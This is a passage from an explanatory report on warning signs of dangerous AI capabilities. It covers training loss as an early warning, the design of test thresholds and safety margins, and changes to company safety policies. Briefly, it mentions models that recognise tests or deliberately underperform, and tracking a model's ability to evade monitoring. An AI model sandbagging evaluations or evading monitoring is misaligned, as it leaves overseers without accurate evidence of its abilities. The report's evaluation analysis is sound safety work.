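Cybench comes closest to testing a dangerous ability, but its forecast is supported by less evidence than a reader might assume from the numbers. Pimpale and colleagues checked their methods on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, where the error was 8 to 10 points, and then applied them to agents. An agent that has to complete dozens of steps may improve differently from a model that answers single questions, so the error may be different for agents.

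Post-training makes the problem worse. The ladder study, the fine-tuning study and Howe's experiments all forecast what pretraining alone would produce, and the ladder study even took its target scores before the final stage of pretraining. The capability boundaries do include post-training, and they moved most on mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers. It is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer gained access, so skill at cyberattacks will probably behave more like skill at mathematics than like performance on a test of knowledge. A forecast based on pretraining compute could therefore be out of date within months.

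For abilities that are still absent, only two methods have produced positive results, one from Howe and one from Snell and colleagues. Both need the tester to know a great deal about the ability beforehand. Snell and colleagues' method requires fine-tuning a model on hundreds of worked examples. These exist for school mathematics, and testers could write them for computer intrusion, but a collection of worked examples for making a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. The fine-tuning may also work less well on agents, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge, because a long task combines many skills that a small set of examples may not teach.

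None of these methods can identify an ability that nobody has thought to test. The broad measures used to forecast agents' performance may help somewhat, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a single number summarising general ability accounts for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. A developer whose forecast shows that number rising unusually fast has reason to test the next model more widely and more often.

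## Training loss as a warning signal

Developers forecast loss better than any other quantity, and they can track it without having to think of a danger beforehand. This makes it appealing to treat a falling loss as the warning instead of forecasting particular abilities. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed something similar for the whole industry.

### OpenAI's proposal

Companies had mostly kept their losses secret, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's would show competitors where it stood. He gave figures for 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model of November 2026. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out text from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarizes the post and lists several of the values. The last column below converts each loss into the probability a model typically gives the actual next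 token (a geometric average).

| Point on the scale | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

The typical probability rose by only seven percentage points between GPT-4 and a model that could do groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki could match abilities to the first three rows because those models already existed. The last row is a forecast, with no ability listed.

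He suggested that developers adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. A developer could check a planned run against such a limit before starting, because small models are enough to forecast the final loss. But the forecast would have to be unusually accurate. An error of 4%, typical of the best published methods, amounts to 0.03 at a loss of 0.76, which is half the distance from 0.76 to 0.70.

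Pachocki named four difficulties himself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list them in a reply for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress:

- companies' figures are hard to compare;
- a loss is detached from the evaluations that would tell a developer what to do;
- it takes no account of advances outside pretraining;
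- nobody knows the floor below which it cannot fall.

A given improvement means more when the floor is higher. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 48% of the error that training can remove if the floor were 0.60, but only 25% if it were 0.30.

The comparison problem is probably the easiest of these to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared test set. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the change in loss from one model to the next within the same family matters most at first. Measuring that change doesn't require a shared test set. Linking loss to particular abilities is harder. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

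### The acceleration of 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, the evaluation nonprofit METR published an analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. They fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss, meeting at a break in February 2026. Before the break, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Afterwards it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

Fewer than ten months of data come after the break, so the ratio is uncertain. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR later gave a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

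Anyone using loss as a warning needs to know whether the new pace will last. At 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the old pace.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it had a new base model, code-named Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used its accumulated compute for several larger runs in quick succession. If so, the steep line reflects delayed scaling and should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. gw isn't certain of this but considers it the default hypothesis.

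Another explanation is that research has sped up because AI now does part of it. If so, the pace could hold or increase. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a similar surge of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, and that he expects AI to contribute. METR has looked for this effect at Anthropic, where benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025. It judged that AI probably drove much of the speedup, but it had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

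The break could also be partly an artifact. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, noting that OpenAI measured loss on code and that recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov found that this made little difference for open-weight models, whose losses on code, web text and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. This 2024 change cannot have caused a break in 2026, but if the newer tokens are longer, and so harder to predict, it could have hidden some earlier progress and made the first line look too flat.

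More data would help distinguish these explanations. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the recent models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, OpenAI simply used more compute. If they lie below it, the company found better methods, though the graph alone would not show whether people or AI discovered them. The next few models will also help, because any catching up would be temporary.

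Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The two companies use different text, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been relatively flat beforehand while Anthropic's had kept falling. This fits the idea that catching up accounts for some of OpenAI's sevenfold figure, but catching up doesn't explain why Anthropic would have sped up as well.

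### GPT-4o and o3

The most serious problem with loss as a warning is that a model can become much more capable while its loss stays the same. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models, scored on AECI, Anthropic's internal counterpart to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

According to Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, the ECI combines more than fifty benchmarks into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI built it to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It still works once the best models score almost perfectly on the easier benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that scores at the frontier rise by 16.6 points a year.

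oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four models.

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives an estimate of how much a better base model raises the score. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, o3's improvement of 0.002 in loss should have added less than one point. Its score actually rose by 22 points, so almost all of the gain came from something other than pretraining. The calculation is rough because it extrapolates linearly from only two models, each with its own post-training, but no reasonable correction would explain the remaining 21 points. If AECI and ECI have similar scales, 22 points is about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

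The likely cause is reinforcement learning. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives an outside best guess that OpenAI made its reasoning models by training existing base models, such as GPT-4o, on problems that a program could grade. If so, we would expect nearly identical losses. When it launched o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both reinforcement learning compute and the amount of reasoning per problem another tenfold, and that performance was still improving.

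Reasoning raises benchmark scores without lowering loss because models can use it on benchmarks but not when loss is measured. If a mathematics problem on a benchmark needs 2,000 tokens of working, o3 can write out the working, notice a mistake, go back and then answer. When OpenAI measures loss, the base model has to give a probability for the next token of a fixed text without writing any working first. Pachocki notes that this kind of reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

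The pattern isn't peculiar to OpenAI. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Someone watching only the underlying models' loss would have seen practically no change in those eleven months. OpenAI's dangerous capability evaluations were more likely to detect a change because they tested o3 after its reinforcement learning. The company concluded that o3 was still below its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

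The index is also an average. The rise from 127 to 149 shows that post-training made o3 much stronger overall, but not whether it improved at finding software flaws, designing experiments or solving school mathematics. A developer would need separate tests to find that out.

### Speeding up at different times

Training loss did not give reliable notice of rising capability at OpenAI, because capability sped up and loss did not, even allowing for a delay. Mowshowitz points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period was almost entirely in post-training and reasoning. Yet capability accelerated during those years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress about two to three times as fast as that of other models.

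The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist adds, in a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that this speed-up at first came from OpenAI alone. Anthropic's ECI scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later. If that is right, the date on which each company scaled up this training would have been a better warning than its training loss.

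In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers have suggested an explanation. Benchmark scores depend on both the strength of the base model and how well the model uses long outputs, and OpenAI's progress may have shifted from the second to the first. Suppose that in one year better reasoning adds 14 points to the index and better pretraining adds 2, and that in the next year they add 6 and 10. The index rises by 16 points both times, but the loss falls much faster in the second year. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its reports.

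An earlier episode shows the opposite mistake. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that progress from pretraining was stalling and warned that laws tied to pretraining scale would miss gains from reasoning. The warning was sound, and the reasoning model o3 appeared three months later. But anyone who concluded that pretraining no longer needed watching would have been unprepared for 2026.

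### When loss becomes a limit

Developers have so far had no reason to distort their loss figures, but a limit on loss would give them one. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. For instance, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but allowed the higher-scoring o3, at 149.

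His next concern is cheating. A company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the measured loss worse while the model stayed just as capable, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, and −ln 0 is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

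An auditor would catch that trick easily, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. A company might split text into tokens in an odd way, or add training data that raises the loss and is hard to counteract. It might also switch to a different training objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, which would make it unclear whether the company is cheating. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any hidden abilities.

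All these tricks make a model look weaker than it is, so a low loss on text that is truly held out is hard to fake and deserves to be taken seriously. A high loss from a company under a limit is weak reassurance.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore shift development towards the stage where loss gives no information and the risk may be greater.

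How much a limit on loss would slow progress is uncertain. Ivanov's estimate comes from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress (95% range: 35% to 75% of the original speed). But the companies that built these models were free to improve their pretraining. Under a limit, they would put more effort into other ways of improving models, so progress may be faster than the historical rate suggests.

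Companies could also keep looking for better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit then ended, or somebody broke it or stole the methods, loss could drop very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict this research as well. They still favour Pachocki's proposal on balance, if a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary delay has value and companies could improve a flawed standard later.

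### What a falling loss can warn of

Much of this criticism concerns loss as a *limit*. Loss has a narrower purpose as a warning, and it serves part of that purpose well. A developer can forecast before a run that the base model will be stronger than any it has trained, and can refine the forecast as the run proceeds. Few other measurements are available so early. Published losses can also alert outsiders. Anthropic's curve showed a November model with a much lower loss than its predecessors before the company had released it. Kaplan also published capability scores, which put the model well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, as 机器之心 reports.

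A developer can't learn from such a warning which abilities will improve, how far, or after what further training. A forecast loss of 0.70 is a reason to schedule more tests, widen their range and have safeguards ready sooner, but not to prepare for cyberattacks rather than biological weapons. Measuring loss separately on text about each subject might help a little, since Ivanov found that losses on individual datasets were less consistently correlated than those on broad mixtures. But predicting a textbook on network security is a different task from breaking into a network.

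Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring the first two requires a model that has been through at least some post-training, so the results come later than loss measurements but relate more directly to what could cause harm. The third could show that the next model may arrive sooner than past trends suggest.

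Developers get a warning from loss once per base model, but they may build several generations of products on the same base. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the last useful warning from loss may already have come, and developers would have to test checkpoints from reinforcement learning to get the next one.

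## How an early-warning test is designed

A test on a checkpoint gives early warning only if it sets off an alarm while the model is still too weak to do serious harm. Designers of such a test make three choices. The first is the danger threshold, the level of ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. The second is the warning threshold, a lower level that sets off the alarm. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety margin. The third choice is the interval, which is how much a model may change before testers examine it again.

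The test interval, the margin and the warning threshold constrain one another. A long interval lets the model improve a lot between tests, so it requires a wide margin and therefore a low warning threshold. But low success rates are hard to measure, so beyond some point a longer interval makes the test useless, however carefully the testers run it.

### The danger threshold

Companies usually define danger by what a person could do with the model's help. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training enough help to create a known threat. For cyberattacks, a model can reach "High" by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

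How much a model helps has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) compared it with search engines and textbooks, and excluded other companies' language models from the baseline. Otherwise, once one company released a dangerous model, the next company's equally dangerous model would look harmless.

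Somebody has to decide which test score corresponds to the danger. In 2023, Anthropic set one such threshold: a model would count as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help if it succeeded on 50% of a list of tasks. Anyone could check that number, but in October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model at this level would not need stronger safeguards after all, and made the threshold a checkpoint that prompts further testing instead.

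Tests of whether a model could help a novice make biological weapons use proxies, such as questions about laboratory methods. A proxy is better at ruling danger out than at proving it. A model that can't answer the questions would be a poor guide, but one that answers them all might still fail to get a novice through the actual lab work. OpenAI likewise states in its Frontier Governance Framework that passing some evaluations does not establish that a model has reached a threshold.

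Some thresholds would be crossed too late to be useful as warnings. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, and labels one of them a lagging indicator. The lagging indicator applies when AI has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and has kept up that pace for several months. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026 and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

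### The safety margin

The margin has to cover the combined effect of the model's improvement before the next test, the extra ability that better elicitation will bring out later, and measurement error.

It helps to measure success in log-odds, because a change from 1% to 2% is a much bigger step than a change from 50% to 51%. The log-odds of a success rate *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 7% has log-odds of about −2.6. If log-odds rise steadily, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose that:

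- the log-odds of success rise by 0.6 with each doubling of effective compute;
- testers examine the model after every fourfold increase in effective compute;
- better elicitation will later be worth as much as a fivefold increase;
- danger begins at a success rate of 50%.

If *d* is the danger threshold, *w* the warning threshold, *r* the rise per doubling, *g* the growth between tests and *h* the value of later elicitation, then

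$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w} = \ln\frac{d}{1-d} - r\,(\log_2 g + \log_2 h)$$

A fourfold increase is 2 doublings and a fivefold increase is about 2.32, so the margin is 4.32 doublings, or 2.59 in log-odds.

| What the margin covers | Effective compute below danger | Log-odds | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 | 50% |
| Growth until the next test | 4 times | −1.20 | 23% |
| Growth and later elicitation | 20 times | −2.59 | 7% |

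The alarm should therefore go off at about 7%. With an alarm at 20%, a model that scored just under the threshold could reach 77% by the next test if someone used better elicitation.

The 7% figure still leaves no margin for measurement error. On a test of 50 tasks, 7% is three or four successes. An alarm set at four successes would miss a model whose true success rate is exactly 7% about 54% of the time. An alarm set at one success would catch that model 97% of the time, but it would also go off about 40% of the time for a model with a true rate of 1%. In this example, a model at 1% would need about 200 times more effective compute to become dangerous without better elicitation.

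More tasks would solve this. On a test of 500 tasks, an alarm at 25 successes would catch the 7% model about as reliably, and would almost never go off for the 1% model. Running 500 tasks takes little time if they are questions that a program can mark, but far more if they are simulated break-ins that take hours each.

The necessary margin also depends on whether the developer pauses training after an alarm. If training continues while engineers build the safeguards, the margin has to cover the model's improvement in capabilities during that time.

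### When ability grows faster than expected

Suppose the log-odds rise by 1.2 per doubling instead of 0.6, while the rest of the example stays the same, including the margin of a factor of 20 in effective compute. The warning threshold then falls from about 7% to about 0.6%. A model at that level could be dangerous by the next test, yet a 50-task test would show no successes about 76% of the time. Testers would need about 540 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

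That calculation assumes the testers know that growth has sped up. If they don't, they will keep the alarm threshold at 7%. A model that scored just below that would reach 45% by the next test, or 93% with better elicitation, without having set off the alarm.

Early warning fails when an ability grows suddenly, because the margin depends on a rate of growth that testers can measure only once the ability has begun to appear. They need scores from at least two models to estimate the rate, and small tests give poor estimates. If one model solves 1 task out of 50 and a model with four times the effective compute solves 3, the best estimate is a rise of about 0.57 in log-odds per doubling, but chance alone could easily explain the difference. If both models score zero, testers cannot estimate the rate. Sudden growth is especially likely on long tasks, because small improvements in each step compound.

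Testers can partly get around the problem by adding easier tasks. Suppose the model's log-odds of success are 3 higher on an easier set of break-ins. When it solves 0.6% of the hard ones, it will solve about 10% of the easy ones, so it will almost certainly solve some in a 50-task test. This works only if both sets require the same skill and the gap in log-odds stays constant as models improve. If the hard tasks need something that the easy ones don't, testers can infer little from success on the easy ones about when models will solve the hard ones.

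Easier tests can also save money. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed testing in stages, with a simple multiple-choice test first and a more thorough evaluation only for models that did well. In 2025, OpenAI similarly divided its tests into automated "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives", which can include expert testers and laboratory studies. With staged testing, a model that has the capability but does badly on the first test never gets the more thorough one.

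### Getting a model to show what it can do

Testers can bring out hidden ability in several ways. The easiest is to change the prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, for example, they ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, so it can build on intermediate results.

The next step up is to give the model tools. A model with a command line can run a program, read the error message and correct its mistake. The scaffolding around it can keep notes, break a long job into parts and prompt the model to continue when it stops too early.

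Testers can also let the model use more computation on each task, either by giving it more room to reason or by letting it try many times and keeping the best result (known as best-of-N). Finally, they can fine-tune the model to teach it the type of task or to train it not to refuse. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so only the developer, customers who buy fine-tuning as a service, and anyone who has the parameters can do it.

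The gains can be large. In the comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, the better setup raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software problems from 33% to 62%, a gain of 1.2 in log-odds. At the rate in the invented example, that is equivalent to two doublings of effective compute, or a fourfold increase. Snell and colleagues got a gain of similar size on the MMLU exam questions by fine-tuning.

More recently, Ivanov estimated that improvements outside pretraining raise the general capability score of open-weight models by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity. At that rate, six months of improvements add about 3.5 points, or roughly two and a half months of progress at the frontier. Part of this gain came from large reinforcement learning runs that few attackers could afford, so the rate probably overstates what outsiders could add to a finished model.

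Repeated attempts can matter even more. A model with a 7% chance of success has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can make ten attempts, and can tell which one worked, has therefore used up the whole margin in the example without improving the model. This is realistic for some cyberattacks, because attackers can tell when they have got into a computer, though failed attempts may alert the defenders. It is much less realistic for a biological weapon, where each attempt uses up materials and takes weeks of work. Before choosing the margin, testers therefore have to decide how many attempts the danger threshold allows.

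The usual standard is that testers should try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would. Anthropic's first policy counted an ability if someone could bring it out with post-training that cost less than 1% of the total for training the model. For a $200 million run, that would be less than $2 million. Anthropic expected this to be more than enough to fine-tune away a model's refusals, so a model could cross the threshold even if it refused every dangerous request.

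The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) called for testing the "worst known case", including versions of the model without safeguards that OpenAI had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. The 2025 version is less strict about fine-tuning. It calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolding, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release the parameters. But an attacker who stole the parameters could also fine-tune the model, so this narrower approach relies on OpenAI preventing theft.

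Even strong elicitation finds only the capabilities that current methods can bring out. OpenAI treats any single round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can test it again when better methods appear, so the margin has to last only until then. But nobody can retest or withdraw a stolen copy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) therefore includes some margin in case someone steals the model in the months after testing and improves it.

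Attackers may also put more effort into elicitation than the testers did. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes an exception for research on AI itself, because Google doesn't expect outsiders to work much harder on that than its own staff do. Google may therefore use its own progress at speeding up research as evidence of what the model can do. That evidence is more realistic than a benchmark, but it is available only once staff are using the model.

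A model may also recognise a test or deliberately underperform, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Testing an unfinished model

Tests of a pretraining checkpoint usually understate what the finished model will be able to do, partly because the checkpoint has had less training. It also hasn't had post-training, so it may fail a simulated break-in by rambling or stopping after two commands, even though it has learned how to exploit the security flaw.

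A checkpoint from the middle of a long training run can be weaker than a finished model trained with the same amount of compute. This is because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of pretraining, which tends to lower the loss quickly. Anthropic warned in 2023 that performance may not rise in proportion to compute partway through training.

The most direct remedy is to briefly post-train a copy of the checkpoint and test that copy. Anthropic committed to this in its first policy, and relied on the safety margin to cover whatever the shorter training missed. It also suggested adjusting task difficulty for unfinished models, and said it might move to full fine-tuning of checkpoints as the stakes rose. Full fine-tuning would give a better estimate, but no developer could repeat today's large reinforcement learning runs for every checkpoint.

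Testers can also use the previous generation to estimate what post-training will add. Suppose the last base model solved 2% of the tasks and the finished version solved 20%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. If a new base model solves 4%, adding the same gain predicts that the finished version will solve about 34%. This estimate takes little effort, but it will be too low if post-training has improved since the previous generation. For example, an estimate for o3 based on GPT-4o's post-training would have missed almost everything that made o3 stronger.

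Anthropic's 2025 policy had a simpler check for cases where a model turned out to need stronger security than the company could provide. Anthropic would not train another model at least as capable until the security was in place. To enforce this, it would track the new model's effective compute during pretraining and pause training when that matched the earlier model's. This avoids having to test a half-trained model for dangerous capabilities, but it works only once an earlier model has crossed the threshold for stronger security.

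### The companies' first rules

METR proposed in 2023 that developers write down in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards and how they would test for those abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve companies with such a policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each included a testing interval in the first version of their policies.

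| First version | Growth in effective compute that requires a test | Other triggers | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every 3 months | 6 times |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6 times, or 3 months of fine-tuning |

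Some companies worded their plans more firmly than others. Anthropic wrote that it "will conduct" tests "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". OpenAI promised to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training, and listed the twofold increase as one occasion for testing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* only stated an aim to test "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress".

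These intervals can leave long gaps between tests. Suppose a 20-week run uses compute at a steady rate and ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last model the company tested. A twofold rule would require tests in about weeks 2.5, 5, 10 and 20. A fourfold rule would require them in weeks 5 and 20, although Anthropic's three-month rule would add one in about week 18. A sixfold rule would require only one, in week 7.5. Because the intervals are multiples of compute, the longest gap comes late in the run, when the model is strongest.

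The invented example shows how each interval affects the warning threshold. The other assumptions are unchanged, and each model is exactly at its warning threshold.

| Interval | Warning threshold | Chance of no success in 50 tasks | Warning threshold if ability grows twice as fast | Chance of no success in 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 40% |
| 4 times | 7% | 3% | 0.6% | 76% |
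| 6 times | 5% | 8% | 0.3% | 87% |

At the slower rate, a 50-task test would usually detect something with any of the three intervals. At the faster rate, even the twofold rule leaves a 40% chance of detecting nothing. Testing more often helps, but it doesn't make up for too small a test or an ability that develops too quickly.

Anthropic explained its margin more fully than the others. It set the margin at a factor of six, larger than the factor of four between tests, so that training could continue during the tests. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning threshold at one test and is past it at the next, with a factor of 1.5 left before the danger threshold. If training runs at a steady rate and that second test comes in week 8, the model would cross the danger threshold in week 12. Google's margin equaled its interval, which in the worst case leaves no time to run the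 test or act on the result.

Neither company's margin was clearly large enough to cover growth in effective compute and better fine-tuning together. Between two tests, a model could gain almost six times as much effective compute and almost three months of fine-tuning improvements. If those improvements were equivalent to a threefold increase in compute, the total increase would be close to 18 times, and a margin of six would be too small. A fivefold gain from later elicitation would also have exceeded the factor of 1.5 that Anthropic had left over.

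Another weakness was the unit of measurement, effective compute, which Anthropic proposed to track through measures such as loss on a test set. A rule based only on multiples of effective compute measured this way would not have required a new test of o3, whose loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's. The calendar rules were meant to cover this kind of improvement. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it still measured post-training progress in calendar time because it had no better metric.

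### How the rules changed

Anthropic found its own rules hard to follow. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, it reported that it had completed its latest tests three days late, which it said had allowed better elicitation (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N. In one area, the testers had not designed their evaluations to establish the sixfold margin, because they could not confidently predict a margin with existing techniques. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than a minimal risk.

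The missing margin matters much more than the three days. To set a sixfold margin, testers must be able to predict what a model will score when it is a factor of six short of danger, and Anthropic had found that it couldn't. In its review, Anthropic relied instead on rough predictions and on the observation that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It acknowledged that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

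The second version of the policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold interval but extended the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently instead of thoroughly. The invented example gives this reasoning some support, because halving the interval from fourfold to twofold gains one doubling of margin, whereas closing the elicitation gap would gain 2.3 doublings. But six months is a long time if progress speeds up, as it did in 2026.

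That version also replaced the sixfold margin with a requirement that Anthropic show a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold before the next round of testing, barring surprising advances in post-training methods. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The 2025 version kept this approach and called for informal forecasts of how test results would change. It also let the responsible executive limit further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model was just below the threshold.

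A burden of proof deals with measurement error better than a fixed score does, because uncertainty counts against the model. OpenAI takes a similar approach in its Frontier Governance Framework and reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. But outsiders can't check a judgement as easily as a number, and a company under commercial pressure decides for itself when the evidence is good enough.

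Anthropic abandoned the compute interval when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also requires an additional analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The three-to-six-month interval governs when Anthropic has to report and does not require a test at a particular point in a training run.

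Anthropic also no longer promises to meet its recommended safeguards regardless of what competitors do. It can still pause, and it commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. But a company that may keep training after a warning needs a larger margin than one that will stop, and the 2026 policy doesn't specify a margin.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework uses a margin but not the sixfold interval. It requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, staff examine checkpoints at the end of a post-training run and decide whether the model has changed enough to need another full assessment. The framework's "alert thresholds" are meant to signal that a model may reach a danger threshold before the next full assessment. If progress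 is so fast that the margin no longer seems adequate, Google may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds.

This suits a developer that updates the same base model many times, since the tests follow the changes. But nobody can calculate how low an alert threshold should be without a limit on how much a model can grow before the next assessment, and Google no longer gives one. The framework also lets Google raise an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if the company concludes that the model is still far from dangerous. That may be the right response to a false alarm, but a company could also do it to ignore a real one, so the quality of the review matters more than the original threshold.

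OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, dropped the twofold rule. It applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, including some agents that only staff use. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, the company will choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to test. OpenAI said it needed automated tests that could keep up because it was releasing models more often and reasoning methods could now unlock new abilities with less training. The weakness is that checkpoint testing for danger now depends on a forecast, so an ability that the forecast misses would go untested during development.

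All three companies therefore dropped fixed compute intervals from their rules. OpenAI also has a framework that it wrote partly to meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under that framework, OpenAI tests covered models before deployment, and its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. The section on risk assessment sets no interval in time or compute.

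## Which warnings came before release

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a report on the model's abilities and risks, called a system card or model card. Readers can look in these reports for answers to five questions about any dangerous ability. Did the developer forecast it before training the model? Did testers see it at a checkpoint? Did the developer know about it before its own staff began using the model? Did the developer know about it before release? Did the developer act on what it knew?

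The reports cover the last two questions much better than the others because developers write them to explain a release. The reports rarely give dates for events during training.

### GPT-4 in 2023

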